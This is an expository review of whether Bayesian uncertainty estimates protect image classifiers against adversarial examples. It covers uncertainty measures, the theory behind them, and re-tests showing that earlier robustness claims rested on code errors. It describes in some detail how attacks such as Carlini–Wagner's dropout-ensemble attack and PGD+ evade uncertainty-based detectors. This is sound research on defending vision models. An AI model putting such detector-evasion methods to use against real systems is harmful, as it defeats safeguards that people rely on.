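The network computes those probabilities from its scores. Training shapes the scores for the training pictures, but they can take almost any value for other inputs. For example, a linear classifier gives a picture with a score of 2 an 88% probability of "cat". An input three times as far from the boundary between the labels scores 6 and gets 99.8%, even if it looks like nothing in the training set. Gal and Smith (2018) point out in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* that a defender can't remove this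 problem through training, because nobody can go through every possible picture outside the training set and teach the network to be unsure of it.

Attacks such as PGD make the problem worse because they keep raising the loss after the label has changed, which tends to leave the network very sure of the wrong answer. In a companion paper, *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) found that iterative attacks on photographs of cats and dogs usually left the network surer of its answer than it was on unattacked photographs.

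Correcting the probabilities doesn't solve this. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, it is right about 90% of the pictures to which it gives a 90% probability. The usual correction, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by one constant that suits ordinary pictures. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, that calibrated networks can still be confidently wrong when the pictures change, as they do when an attacker alters them on purpose.

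### Doubt about the picture and doubt about the model

If several networks fit the training pictures equally well but label a new picture differently, the training data evidently don't settle the answer. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limits in what the model has learned, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data itself, as when a sloppy digit could be a 1 or a 7, and extra training would not remove it.

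Both have a standard measure based on entropy, which is low when one label has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread out:

H(p) = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

Here pₖ is the probability of label k. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat, and with two labels the largest possible entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. If p̄ is the average of the models' predictions, then

H(p̄) = average of H(p) + I.

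The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part, I, is the mutual information between the label and the model's weights, which is how much someone would learn from the true label about which weights are right. It is zero when all the models make the same prediction.

With two models and two labels, the formula gives these values in nats:

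| Predictions | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model is 99% sure, but of opposite labels | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Both models say 50–50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Both models are 99% sure of the same wrong label | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

Total uncertainty (entropy) can be high either because two models confidently predict different digits or because both models' predictions are split over an ambiguous picture. A detector based on it would therefore raise false alarms on sloppy but unattacked digits. Smith and Gal showed the difference by turning one digit into another in two ways. Blending the pixels produced two faint, overlapping digits, unlike anything in the training set, while an autoencoder produced plausible digits between the two. Entropy rose with both methods, but mutual information peaked only for the pixel blends.

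The bottom row of the table is what an attacker wants. Mutual information can never exceed total uncertainty, so, as Smith and Gal point out, an attack that makes the average prediction confident also makes the mutual information low. If the average reaches 99% for the wrong label, the mutual information can't be more than 0.056. But the average can't be confident while the models strongly disagree, so the attacker needs one perturbation that fools nearly all of them in the same way.

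Gillis and Trappenberg describe work by Lisa Wimmer and colleagues showing that mutual information can be low when models disagree but none is confident. If one model gives two labels probabilities of 60% and 40%, and another gives them 40% and 60%, the models choose different labels, yet the mutual information is only 0.02. Some researchers instead compare the models' predictions in pairs, and others use the variance of the probabilities, which Smith and Gal show is roughly proportional to mutual information. These alternatives differ in how sensitive they are to disagreement, but all are zero when every model makes the same prediction, so none would detect an attack that fools every model equally.

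The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also partly a convention. Gillis and Trappenberg note that the same variability can count as either, depending on the type of model and the information it receives.

### Where the plausible models come from

A Bayesian neural network defines its plausible models by starting with a probability distribution over the weights, the prior, and updating it with the training data:

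p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) · p(w).

The result, called the posterior, favours weights w that fit the training pictures and are likely under the prior. The network's prediction is the average over the whole posterior. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a large network, so every practical method replaces the posterior with a sample or an approximation.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) comes closest to the true posterior. It treats the weights as the position of a ball on a landscape whose valleys are the weights that fit well. It gives the ball a random push, uses the gradient to follow its path for a number of steps, and then accepts or rejects the new position. The acceptance rule ensures that, in the long run, the ball's positions follow the posterior. Gillis and Trappenberg call HMC a gold-standard reference, but it requires a lot of computation, is hard to scale and is sensitive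 to its settings.

Variational inference takes less computation. It replaces the posterior with a simple distribution, typically a separate bell curve for every weight, and adjusts the averages and spreads until the simple distribution is as close as possible to the posterior. This doubles the number of values to learn. It also tends to understate uncertainty, because it measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the approximation to the posterior. Suppose the posterior consists of two equally good clusters of weights, far apart. An approximation that matches one cluster and ignores the other has a divergence of only ln 2, but one that also covers the bad weights between them has a much larger divergence. The method therefore usually fits one cluster and leaves out every model in the others.

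Dropout is a training method that randomly switches off network units at each step. If dropout stays on when the network classifies a picture, each pass gives a slightly different prediction, and the spread of predictions measures uncertainty. In theory this is a form of variational inference. It needs no extra training, but the predictions are too similar because they come from variants of one network. The uncertainty estimate also depends on how many units dropout switches off.

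Gal and Smith compared dropout with HMC on handwritten digits. They used an autoencoder to arrange pictures on a two-dimensional map and measured the mutual information at each point. Far from the training digits, dropout had "holes", regions where the network confidently labelled meaningless pictures. An ensemble of dropout networks filled some of these holes, and HMC had none.

The most direct method is an ordinary ensemble, in which a defender trains several networks, often five, from different random starting points and compares their answers. Separate starting points tend to lead to different clusters of good weights, which variational inference and dropout miss. The computation needed rises in proportion to the number of networks. Some versions reduce it by sharing most of the weights between members, but the members can then become nearly identical, so comparing their answers reveals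 little about uncertainty.

Evidential networks don't need sampling. In one pass, the network outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of label probabilities. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (Yoon and Kim, 2025) gives the standard recipe, in which each parameter αₖ is 1 plus the "evidence" for label k. With two labels and no evidence, both parameters are 1 and every split of the probability between them is equally plausible. With evidence of 99 for each label, both parameters are 100. The expected probabilities are 50–50 in both cases, but their standard deviation falls from 29 percentage points to about 3.5, which distinguishes a lack of evidence from strong evidence that the picture is ambiguous.

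Training minimises

E( ‖y − π‖² ) + λ · KL( Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1) ).

Here y is 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others, π is a list of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution, and α̃ is α with the correct label's parameter reset to 1. The first term rewards putting probability on the correct label, and the second penalises evidence for wrong ones. The results are sensitive to the weight λ and the form of this penalty, and the network can be overconfident about pictures very different from its training data.

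Yoon and Kim also found that a standard evidential network trained on clear and ambiguous digits assigned about the same epistemic uncertainty to ambiguous digits as to pictures of clothing, although only the clothing was unfamiliar. They suspect that a single Dirichlet distribution is too simple, and replace it with a mixture of several. Attacks pose a more basic problem because the evidence is an output of a single network. Anyone who has the gradient can try to raise the evidence for a wrong label directly, without fooling several models at once.

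The table gives approximate costs relative to one ordinary network, with Gillis and Trappenberg's ratings of how well each method spots unfamiliar pictures.

| Method | Training | Classifying a picture | Spotting unfamiliar pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC and similar sampling | Very high | One pass per sample | Medium |
| Variational inference | 2× | One pass per sample | Medium |
| Dropout when classifying | 1× | One pass per sample | Medium |
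| Ensemble of five | 5× | 5× | High |
| Evidential and related networks | 1× | 1× | Medium to high |

These ratings come from studies that used different networks and datasets, and the studies tested inputs such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles, not attacked images. Even so, HMC doesn't outrank dropout, so a more faithful posterior may not give a better warning.

### Off the data

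Natural pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, a thin surface called the data manifold. Training constrains networks' predictions on that surface but not elsewhere. An attacker's perturbation pushes a picture off the surface, where equally good networks can disagree. Their disagreement, a sign of uncertainty, should in theory reveal the attack. Smith and Gal see uncertainty as a stand-in for distance from the surface, which is hard to measure directly because pixel differences are a poor guide to how alike two pictures look.

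The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that the networks are unlikely to agree on a wrong answer. Experiments by Ilyas and colleagues showed that separately trained networks learn many of the same fragile patterns, so an attacked image may well mislead the whole ensemble in the same way.

Attacked images may not always leave the surface that the data lie on, either. In 2018, Justin Gilmer and colleagues built a dataset from two spheres in a high-dimensional space, one inside the other, each with its own label. They trained a network on 50 million points and could still find points exactly on the spheres that it misclassified. Gal and Smith reply that the network didn't have the data's rotational symmetry built in. If its answer couldn't change when the spheres rotate, one training point from each sphere would determine the label of every other point. This reply works for spheres,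 but nobody knows the equivalent symmetries of photographs.

### A network with no adversarial images

Gal and Smith turned the argument into a theorem about an idealised Bayesian network with two labels. They count a prediction as confident if the probability of label 1 is above 1 − ε or below ε. Here ε is a confidence threshold, which they suggest setting to 0.1, and not the attack budget. An adversarial example is then either a picture far from the training data that the network labels confidently, or a slightly changed picture that the network confidently gives one label when it confidently gave the original the other.

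The network has to meet two conditions:

1. It gives the correct label a probability of 1 on every training picture, and on every version of those pictures that a label-preserving change, such as a shift, could produce.
2. Its epistemic uncertainty is above H(ε) everywhere except in a small ball around each of those pictures.

In the proof, the network's output is continuous, so around each training picture there is a ball within which the output stays confident and correct. Outside all the balls, the mutual information is above H(0.1), or 0.325 nats. Total uncertainty is at least as large as mutual information, so it also exceeds 0.325 nats, and the predicted probability must lie between 10% and 90%. For every possible picture, the network is therefore either confident and correct or not confident, and neither case counts as adversarial.

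The argument depends mostly on the second condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they have shown only what would follow if such a network existed, not that one does. They add that its uncertainty would have to rise fast enough as an image moves away from the data. On CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 moves an image a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74, so the uncertainty would have to rise within a short distance.

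The theorem also doesn't specify how large the balls are. If they are smaller than the attack budget, an attacker can push a picture out of its ball and make the network unsure. This isn't an adversarial example by Gal and Smith's definition, but a refusal to answer would count as a failure in robust accuracy. A look-up table that recognises its training pictures and refuses everything else would be safe in the same sense, but useless. The first condition is meant to rule this out by requiring the balls to cover all natural pictures. For real photographs, Gal and Smith accept that it is very difficult to say which changes preserve the label. They take good accuracy on new pictures as a sign that networks capture enough of these changes.

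### When the gradients cancel

A second line of theory concerns the average prediction rather than the disagreement. In 2020, Ginevra Carbone and colleagues proved a symmetry of very wide neural networks and conjectured that it could protect Bayesian ones from attack. Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues proved a version of the conjecture in *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022).

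Suppose a corner pixel, x₂, is black (zero) in every training picture, and the label depends on another pixel, x₁. A linear network computes the score a·x₁ + b·x₂. Training determines a but not b, so a network with b = 5 fits the data as well as one with b = −5. An attacker who increases x₂ by 0.1 raises the first network's score by 0.5 and lowers the second's by 0.5. Either network is vulnerable alone, but the average of their scores doesn't change. The gap between the scores grows, and a detector would look for this disagreement.

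The general argument has three steps. If a network has zero loss everywhere on the data surface, the loss is flat along the surface, and any gradient an attacker could use must point away from it at a right angle. Carbone and colleagues showed that for every infinitely wide network with such a gradient there is another that fits the data equally well and has the opposite gradient. Bortolussi and colleagues then showed that the posterior balances these gradients, so that at every point on the surface

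E( ∇⊥ f(x, w) ) = 0.

Here ∇⊥ f is the component of the gradient of the network's output f that is perpendicular to the surface, and E is the average over the posterior.

This last step relies on the known result that an infinitely wide Bayesian network with independent bell-curve priors behaves like a Gaussian process. The average prediction of a Gaussian process is a weighted sum of similarities between the new picture and the training pictures. If all the training pictures lie in a flat space, a tiny step away from that space at a right angle leaves those similarities unchanged to a first approximation, so the average prediction has no slope in that direction.

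A zero slope at the starting point doesn't guarantee safety further out. After its first step, PGD usually computes gradients off the surface, where the theorem no longer applies. What happens there depends on the Gaussian process. With the common similarity function exp(−distance²/2), a move of length d at a right angle to the surface multiplies the average score by exp(−d²/2). The score shrinks towards zero but never changes sign, so the move makes the classifier less sure without changing its prediction. Other similarity functions may not guarantee this.

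The assumptions are demanding, and real networks break most of them.

| Assumption | Real image classifiers |
|---|---|
| The network is infinitely wide | Layers have a limited number of units |
| The prediction averages over the exact posterior | Practical methods approximate it, and often understate its spread |
| Natural pictures fill a flat space | A half-and-half blend of a frog and a lorry would have to count as natural |
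| The loss is zero on every natural picture | An undefended CIFAR-10 network mislabels about 5% of new pictures |
| The attacker follows gradients | Square Attack and others don't need them |

Flatness is the least realistic of these for photographs. Bortolussi and colleagues argue that a prediction depends mainly on nearby training pictures, so the surface may only need to be roughly flat close to each picture. This is plausible, but they don't prove it. The approximate posterior may matter more in practice, because the cancellation requires the posterior to give equal weight to networks with opposite gradients. A method that samples from one cluster of weights, or an ensemble of five networks, isn't guaranteed to include such networks.

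Incomplete cancellation could leave a gradient that an attacker can still use. As Bortolussi and colleagues acknowledge, FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny remainder can guide the attack if the signs are still meaningful. On a toy problem with two inputs, they found that the average right-angle gradient shrank but did not vanish, falling from 0.056 with 16 hidden units to 0.013 with 512.

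A very small gradient is also the usual symptom of gradient masking. In the corner-pixel example, the average prediction is flat, so no attack on that pixel could change it. In a real network, a failed gradient attack looks the same whether the prediction is flat or the direction that would change it is hidden. The theorem doesn't establish which is true of a given network. That evidence has to come from its developers' supporting experiments, which other researchers have since re-tested.

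## Does uncertainty survive an attacker who knows about it?

One of the first uncertainty-based detectors, described in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017), ran a dropout network 50 times on each picture and measured how much its label probabilities varied. It also estimated density, meaning how closely the picture's features in the last hidden layer resembled those of training pictures with the predicted label. It then combined the two measures into one score, using a simple formula fitted to examples of the same attacks.

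The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10. The last column, the AUC, is the chance that the combined score ranks a random attacked picture as more suspicious than a random unattacked one, so guessing would give 50%. BIM is closely related to PGD, and JSMA changes a few pixels by a large amount.

| Attack | Attacked pictures with more uncertainty than the original | Attacked pictures with lower density than the original | AUC of the combined score |
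|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 74.7 | 70.1 | 72.23 |
| BIM, stopped at the first wrong label | 83.4 | 76.4 | 81.05 |
| BIM, continued well past that point | 4.0 | 98.8 | 95.41 |
| JSMA | 93.5 | 91.5 | 91.52 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 92.9 | 92.4 | 92.17 |

The detector looks useful overall, but its uncertainty estimate had already failed against an attack that nobody designed to evade detection. The attack was ordinary BIM, except that it kept running after the label changed. Only 4.0% of the attacked images had higher uncertainty than the originals, and the detector's combined score held up because of the density estimate.

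### Fooling every version of the network

Later that year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods against attackers who knew about them. They measured how large a change each attack needed instead of setting a budget in advance. Their basic attack looks for the picture x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), with ℓ(x′) = max( largest other score − score of the attacker's label, −κ ).

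The first part keeps the total change small, and the second pushes the attacker's label ahead of the others until it leads by κ. The constant c balances the two.

The density estimate did badly on CIFAR-10 even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it. In 80% of cases, the attacked image had a higher density score than the original. Feinman and colleagues had found the reverse, but they used a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that changes as few pixels as possible.

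Dropout uncertainty did much better. It caught 95% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures when the attacker ignored the detector. Carlini and Wagner then tried to fool the classifier and the detector together by treating "attacked" as an extra class to avoid. This approach had worked against other detectors, but the dropout detector still caught 60% of the pictures. The uncertainty score depends on probabilities that can vary by several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c gave the search a useful balance.

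Their next attempt ignored the uncertainty score altogether. They drew several copies of the network, each with a fixed set of units switched off, and added up the basic loss for all of them:

ℓ′(x′) = ℓ₁(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) + … + ℓ_K(x′).

If every copy gives the same wrong label with high confidence, there is no disagreement to detect. The detector's score is the total variance of the label probabilities across the copies. With two labels, a picture scores 0.32 if half the copies give "frog" a probability of 90% and the other half give "lorry" 90%. It scores only 0.004 if half give "lorry" 90% and the other half give it 99%. At the threshold used on MNIST, 0.02, the detector would flag the first picture and pass the second.

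This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the average total change rose about fivefold, to 1.1, but people still could not see it. On MNIST, it rose from 2.05 to 3.68, which was close to visible. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one of the ten defences that was "not completely broken". They explained that the attack needed larger changes because a perturbation that fools every dropout copy must also work on copies the attacker has never seen, which makes it about as hard to find as one that transfers to another network.

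The need for a larger change could matter when the size of the change is limited. The usual limit on total size for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, less than half the average change this attack needed, although the attack also had to produce a chosen label, which is harder. Under the 8/255 limit, which allows a total size of up to 1.74, dropout offered almost no protection in later tests.

### Mistakes that made the networks look safe

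Smith and Gal tested whether mutual information, the part of the uncertainty that comes from disagreement between models, detects attacks better than total uncertainty. They used a dropout version of ResNet-50 on photographs of cats and dogs, with an attack budget of 10/255, and compared unaltered, attacked and randomly noisy pictures. The results suggested that mutual information could help.

In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) found two errors in the code for this comparison. First, the code left some of the network's layers in training mode during testing, so they rescaled their input using averages over the current batch of pictures instead of fixed averages. Since each batch held only one kind of picture, the network's output could depend on which kind it was. Second, the code clipped the noisy pictures to the range from 0 to 1, although their values were on a scale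 of 0 to 255. This removed most of the detail and made the noisy pictures nearly alike, so the network had little uncertainty about them.

After Feng and colleagues corrected the code, rejecting the most uncertain images removed attacked images no more often than rejecting images at random. Mutual information was no better than total uncertainty. A stronger attack first fooled the network with dropout off, then reduced its uncertainty with dropout on. This attack cut accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector.

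They examined three other papers that claimed robustness for Bayesian networks and had published their code. In all four papers, the attack code applied softmax twice. Softmax is the formula that turns a network's scores into probabilities. Standard attack programs are written to take scores and apply softmax to them, but Bayesian networks usually output probabilities already, because they average the predictions of many networks.

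Suppose a network with ten labels gives the correct one a probability of 100%. A second softmax turns that into 23.2%. If the network instead gives the correct label 0% and one wrong label 100%, the second softmax raises the correct label to 8.5%. The loss that the attack tries to raise can therefore only vary between 1.46 and 2.46, which makes the attack much weaker even though the program still runs.

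Another mistake was to average in the wrong place. Some of the code averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses instead of using the loss of the average prediction. A small example with two networks shows how this can mislead an attack:

| | Correct label, network A | Correct label, network B | Average prediction | Average of the two losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a change to one pixel | 90% | 1% | 45.5% | 2.36 |
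| After the change | 80% | 2% | 41% | 2.07 |

The change helps the attacker because it lowers the average probability of the correct label. But it also lowers the average loss, so an attack designed to raise that loss would not make the change. Network B is already wrong, yet its loss dominates the average because the logarithm magnifies changes to very small probabilities. Carlini and Wagner also added up losses across networks, but each of their losses stops changing once the wrong label leads by κ, so networks that are already fooled by that margin no longer affect the attack.

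The third problem was numerical. In the experiments supporting the vanishing-gradient theorem by Ginevra Carbone, Luca Bortolussi and colleagues, the networks produced scores so large that the computer could not represent the resulting probabilities accurately. For many pictures the computed gradient was zero, which is accidental gradient masking. To avoid this, Feng and colleagues divided the scores by 100 while computing the attack, then tested the attacked pictures on the original network.

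These are the percentages of attacked MNIST digits that the networks labelled correctly. In the re-test, each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the usual limit for MNIST.

| Bayesian method | FGSM, as reported | FGSM, re-tested | PGD, as reported | PGD, re-tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) | 96.0 | 11.62 | 97.0 | 2.19 |
| Variational inference | 93.6 | 51.45 | 93.8 | 0.07 |

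The reported figures already contained a warning. Both networks did slightly better under PGD than under FGSM, although PGD should be the stronger attack.

In the remaining paper, from 2021, Jiaru Zhang and colleagues proposed an extra training term to make Bayesian networks more robust. Their test computed each gradient from one randomly drawn network and used PGD steps thousands of times larger than the budget. After Feng and colleagues corrected the test, accuracy under PGD on MNIST fell from 11.38% to 4.22% at a budget of 0.16, and from 3.64% to 0.04% at 0.3.

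### Bayesian networks against ordinary ones

Correcting bad tests only removes evidence of robustness, so Feng and colleagues also trained their own networks, without adversarial training. They attacked these networks with 40 steps of PGD, and each step used the average prediction of ten networks drawn from the posterior.

The CIFAR-10 experiment compared three Bayesian versions of ResNet-18 with an ordinary one. Function-space variational inference, a newer method, approximates the distribution of the functions the network computes, not just of its weights. The table gives percentage accuracy at 8/255.

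| Network | Ordinary accuracy | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 93.46 | 23.95 | 4.74 |
| Dropout | 94.12 | 26.45 | 4.23 |
| Variational inference | 94.75 | 37.17 | 5.25 |
| Function-space variational inference | 93.48 | 43.85 | 5.18 |

Under PGD, the four networks have practically the same accuracy, and all do worse than random guessing. Feng and colleagues found no significant difference at smaller budgets either, so the result doesn't depend on a budget large enough to defeat every network. Testing with FGSM alone would have suggested that the best Bayesian method nearly doubled robust accuracy.

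HMC is too slow for a network of this size, so Feng and colleagues tested it on a small one with about 100,000 weights. Its accuracy under PGD was 0.57% on MNIST, compared with 1.10% for an ordinary network of the same design. On FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the figures were 6.73% and 8.02%. Feng and colleagues cite 2021 work by Arno Blaas that also found no difference between HMC and an ordinary network on these two collections.

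### Hiding the uncertainty as well

A Bayesian network that gives the wrong label could still be useful if its uncertainty were high. To test this, Feng and colleagues used selective prediction, in which the classifier gives no label when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

Their attack on such a classifier, PGD+, has two stages:

1. It takes 40 PGD steps to move the average prediction away from the label the network first gave.
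2. It takes 40 more steps from there to reduce the total uncertainty, while keeping the picture within the budget around the original.

PGD+ worked better than both an 80-step attack aimed only at the label and an attack on a weighted sum of the two goals. PGD+ doesn't need the correct label because it uses the network's initial prediction instead.

The test set was half unaltered and half attacked pictures. Feng and colleagues rejected the most uncertain pictures first, measured accuracy on the rest, and averaged the result over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If attacks always succeed and the classifier otherwise makes no mistakes, accuracy starts at 50%. A perfect detector removes all the attacked pictures first and raises accuracy to 100%. One that rejects at random leaves it at 50%. The worst detector removes all the unaltered pictures first, and accuracy drops to zero.

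Feng and colleagues give 87.5 as the perfect score, 50 as chance and 12.5 as the worst possible score. Their limits are approximate because they assume that accuracy changes in a straight line as pictures are rejected. When a perfect detector has rejected a quarter of the pictures, two-thirds of the rest are unattacked, rather than the three-quarters a straight line would give. The exact limits are about 84.7 and 15.3, so some of the scores below are even closer to the worst possible result than they seem.

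| Bayesian method and pictures | FGSM | PGD | PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, CIFAR-10 | 76.97 | 22.85 | 19.73 |
| Variational inference, CIFAR-10 | 82.38 | 19.78 | 19.89 |
| Function-space variational inference, CIFAR-10 | 85.16 | 20.82 | 20.09 |
| Function-space variational inference, MNIST | 88.53 | 38.79 | 17.52 |
| HMC, MNIST | 86.67 | 63.16 | 60.16 |
| HMC, FashionMNIST | 76.22 | 47.73 | 41.30 |

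On CIFAR-10, the detectors did much worse than chance, rejecting mostly clean images and keeping the attacked ones. Plain PGD was enough to cause this, even though it targeted only the label, because it made the networks assign higher confidence to their wrong answers than they normally assigned to their right ones. The extra stage mattered more for function-space variational inference on MNIST, where it halved the score.

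HMC on MNIST is the exception. Its score of 60.16 means that uncertainty still helped somewhat to identify which digits had been attacked, although the score is less than a third of the way from chance to perfect. Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing and coming close to the minimum, which overstates how badly HMC did on MNIST. HMC's score fits the earlier finding that it leaves fewer regions where the network is confident without good reason.

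But it is a weak basis for a defence. On FashionMNIST, which is only slightly harder, HMC scored below chance. The attack averaged only ten networks at each step, and averaging more might make it stronger. Larger HMC networks could behave differently, but training them would require a supercomputer.

Feng and colleagues used total uncertainty in all their own detection experiments, and compared it with mutual information only when they repeated the cats-and-dogs test. The missing comparisons probably matter little when an attack makes total uncertainty very small, because mutual information can't exceed it. The researchers also kept the budget fixed in the detection experiments, and suggest varying it in future work. Uncertainty might detect weaker attacks, but this hasn't been shown.

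### Making unfamiliar pictures look familiar

Defenders also use uncertainty to detect pictures that belong to none of the known classes, such as a house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. Any label would be wrong, so the classifier should decline to answer. Feng and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 pictures with an equal number of house numbers, then used PGD to alter only the house numbers so that the network would be less uncertain about them.

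Before the attack, the three Bayesian ResNet-18s scored between 77.5 and 80.5 on the same scale. Afterwards, they scored between 15.2 and 15.3, almost exactly the worst possible result. The networks were more certain about nearly every house number than about the animals and vehicles they had learned to recognise. FGSM barely changed the scores, which were between 73.0 and 78.2 after it was applied.

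HMC again did better than the others but still failed. Its score fell from 83.9 to 47.2 with MNIST digits as the familiar pictures and clothing as the unfamiliar ones, and from 77.6 to 45.1 with the two swapped.

This failure could cause a defender more trouble than a wrong label. If a person reviews the pictures that the classifier rejects, the attack fills the review queue with pictures the classifier could have handled, while the unfamiliar ones skip review.

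### What is left of the theory

Feng and colleagues found that much of the apparent vanishing of gradients in the original experiments came from numerical rounding. Once they fixed that, PGD found good attack directions. This removed the best evidence that real networks come close enough to the theorem's conditions to benefit from it. They don't dispute the theorem itself, that gradients vanish for infinitely wide Bayesian networks, and their experiments couldn't refute it, because no real network meets its conditions.

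HMC's poor accuracy also suggests that crude approximations of the posterior are not the only problem. The small network may be too narrow, or the attack may succeed because it soon leaves the surface on which the theorem holds. Very wide Bayesian networks resemble Gaussian processes, but these may not be safe in practice either. According to Feng and colleagues, Kathrin Grosse and colleagues successfully attacked both the accuracy and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier in 2018.

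Gal and Smith's argument about an idealised network has a similar limitation. PGD+ found confident wrong answers within the usual budget for every method tested on CIFAR-10, so the uncertainty of those networks doesn't rise fast enough away from the data. The theory doesn't include a way to make it do so.

### Attacks that leave the label alone

An attacker can also make a classifier's uncertainty estimates misleading without changing any of its answers. In 2021, Ido Galil and Ran El-Yaniv did this to ordinary and dropout networks with an attack that lowers the network's confidence in its correct answers and raises it in its wrong ones.

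Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly and is least certain about the ten it gets wrong. If it declines to answer those ten, all its remaining answers are right. Now suppose an attack makes it most certain about its ten mistakes. Declining the ten least certain pictures then removes ten correct answers, leaving 80 of 90 right, or 89%, compared with 90% if it had answered everything. Robust accuracy would not reveal this attack, because the labels do not change.

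The attack requires the correct labels, which Feng and colleagues consider a practical difficulty. This doesn't seem a serious problem for someone attacking a single photograph, who can label it by looking at it, and standard PGD uses the correct label too. In 2023, Emanuele Ledda and colleagues dropped this requirement by attacking the uncertainty estimate whether or not the prediction was right, to mislead the person or program relying on that estimate.

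Other ways of estimating uncertainty have similar weaknesses. Feng and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Anna-Kathrin Kopetzki and colleagues in which attacks on Dirichlet-based models, the family that includes evidential networks, damaged both their accuracy and their ability to recognise when a picture was unfamiliar. In 2022, Huimin Zeng and colleagues attacked the uncertainty estimates that ensembles of separately trained networks produce for unfamiliar inputs, and the ensembles failed to detect those inputs. This result matters because ensembles usually do well on unfamiliar pictures that nobody has tampered with, and because Feng and colleagues did not test ensembles.

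### Choosing the whole prediction

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, put such attacks into a general form. They regard PGD+ as a rule of thumb and instead let the attacker specify the desired output. One version targets a single number, such as an average prediction or the entropy, and minimises

( E[g(x′, y)] − G* )².

Here G* is the attacker's target, y is the outcome, and g is the quantity whose average the attacker wants to control. The average is over everything the Bayesian model considers plausible. The other version targets the full list of label probabilities and minimises

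KL( target probabilities ‖ predicted probabilities ).

If the target is 99% "lorry" and 1% "frog", and the classifier predicts 5% and 95%, the divergence is 2.91. If the attack changes the prediction to 95% and 5%, the divergence falls to 0.02. Minimising the divergence therefore sets both the label and the confidence. A target of 50% for each label would instead lower the classifier's confidence, which is useful to an attacker who wants it to reject good pictures.

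The gradient for the single number is twice the product of the current error and the rate at which the average changes. Both factors must be estimated from random draws. Arce and colleagues use separate draws for each, because using the same draws would correlate the estimation errors and make the product wrong on average.

The gradient for the full list of probabilities contains one average divided by another. Using one draw at a time would average each network's own loss gradient instead, which is the mistake Feng and colleagues found in earlier tests. More draws reduce the error but never remove it. Arce and colleagues therefore start from an estimate with few draws and add randomly chosen corrections from estimates that use two, four or eight times as many, and so on. They choose the corrections that use more draws less often but give them more weight, so the result is right on average.

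Their simplest experiment, a regression, which predicts a number instead of a label, shows why uncertainty may not reveal an attack. The model learns from 700 examples in which the outcome is −x₀ + 2x₁ plus random noise with a variance of 1. The attacker starts at x₀ = x₁ = 0, where the prediction is about 0, and wants to raise it to 3. The shortest route is to x₀ = −0.6 and x₁ = 1.2, a distance of 1.34.

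The model's formula for its uncertainty gives a variance of about 1.003 at that point, compared with 1 at the start. The variance barely rises because there is plenty of training data nearby, even though the prediction has moved by three standard deviations of the noise. In this model, an attack can therefore change a prediction greatly with little increase in the estimated uncertainty. The calculation doesn't carry over directly to photographs, where perturbations may leave the region that the data cover.

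### Is detection easier than classification?

In 2022, Florian Tramèr showed that anyone with a robust detector of attacks could use it to build a classifier robust to attacks half as large, given unlimited computing time. Detecting an attack is therefore closer in difficulty to undoing it than it seems, even though a detector only has to flag the image.

Suppose a classifier with a detector handles a certain photograph perfectly at a budget of 8/255. It accepts the original and labels it correctly. For every altered version within 8/255, it either gives the correct label or rejects the picture. Now an attacker sends a version that differs from the original by at most 4/255. The new classifier works as follows:

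1. It searches every picture within 4/255 of the one it received until it finds one that the detector accepts.
2. It returns the label of that picture.

The search always succeeds, because the detector accepts the original, which is within 4/255 of the received picture. The search may find a different picture first, but that picture is also within 4/255 of the received one, so it is within 8/255 of the original. Since the detector accepts this picture too, its label must be correct.

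The same holds for every photograph that the detector handles perfectly. A detector that worked on 90% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 16/255 would therefore imply a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best RobustBench score at 8/255 is 73.71%, so a claim to have built such a detector deserves the same suspicion as a claim to a huge advance in classification.

The argument doesn't prove that detection is impossible. A CIFAR-10 picture has about 10²⁹³¹ neighbours within 4/255, even if colour values are limited to whole numbers, so nobody could run the search. A good detector might therefore exist without leading to any practical classifier. The argument also covers only detectors that work against every perturbation within the budget. Catching only the commonly used attacks is much weaker protection and implies nothing about classification, but it is all that most published detection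 rates measure.

### Who was the attacker?

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) describes a detector for cameras and other vision sensors. A network called SemantiGAN learns to recognise unaltered pictures and five kinds of attack. A second part makes ten altered copies of each picture, for example by flipping, blurring or compressing it, and measures how much the classifier's labels and internal features change. An evidential network then uses five such measurements to classify the picture as an attack or not and to estimate how certain that classification is.

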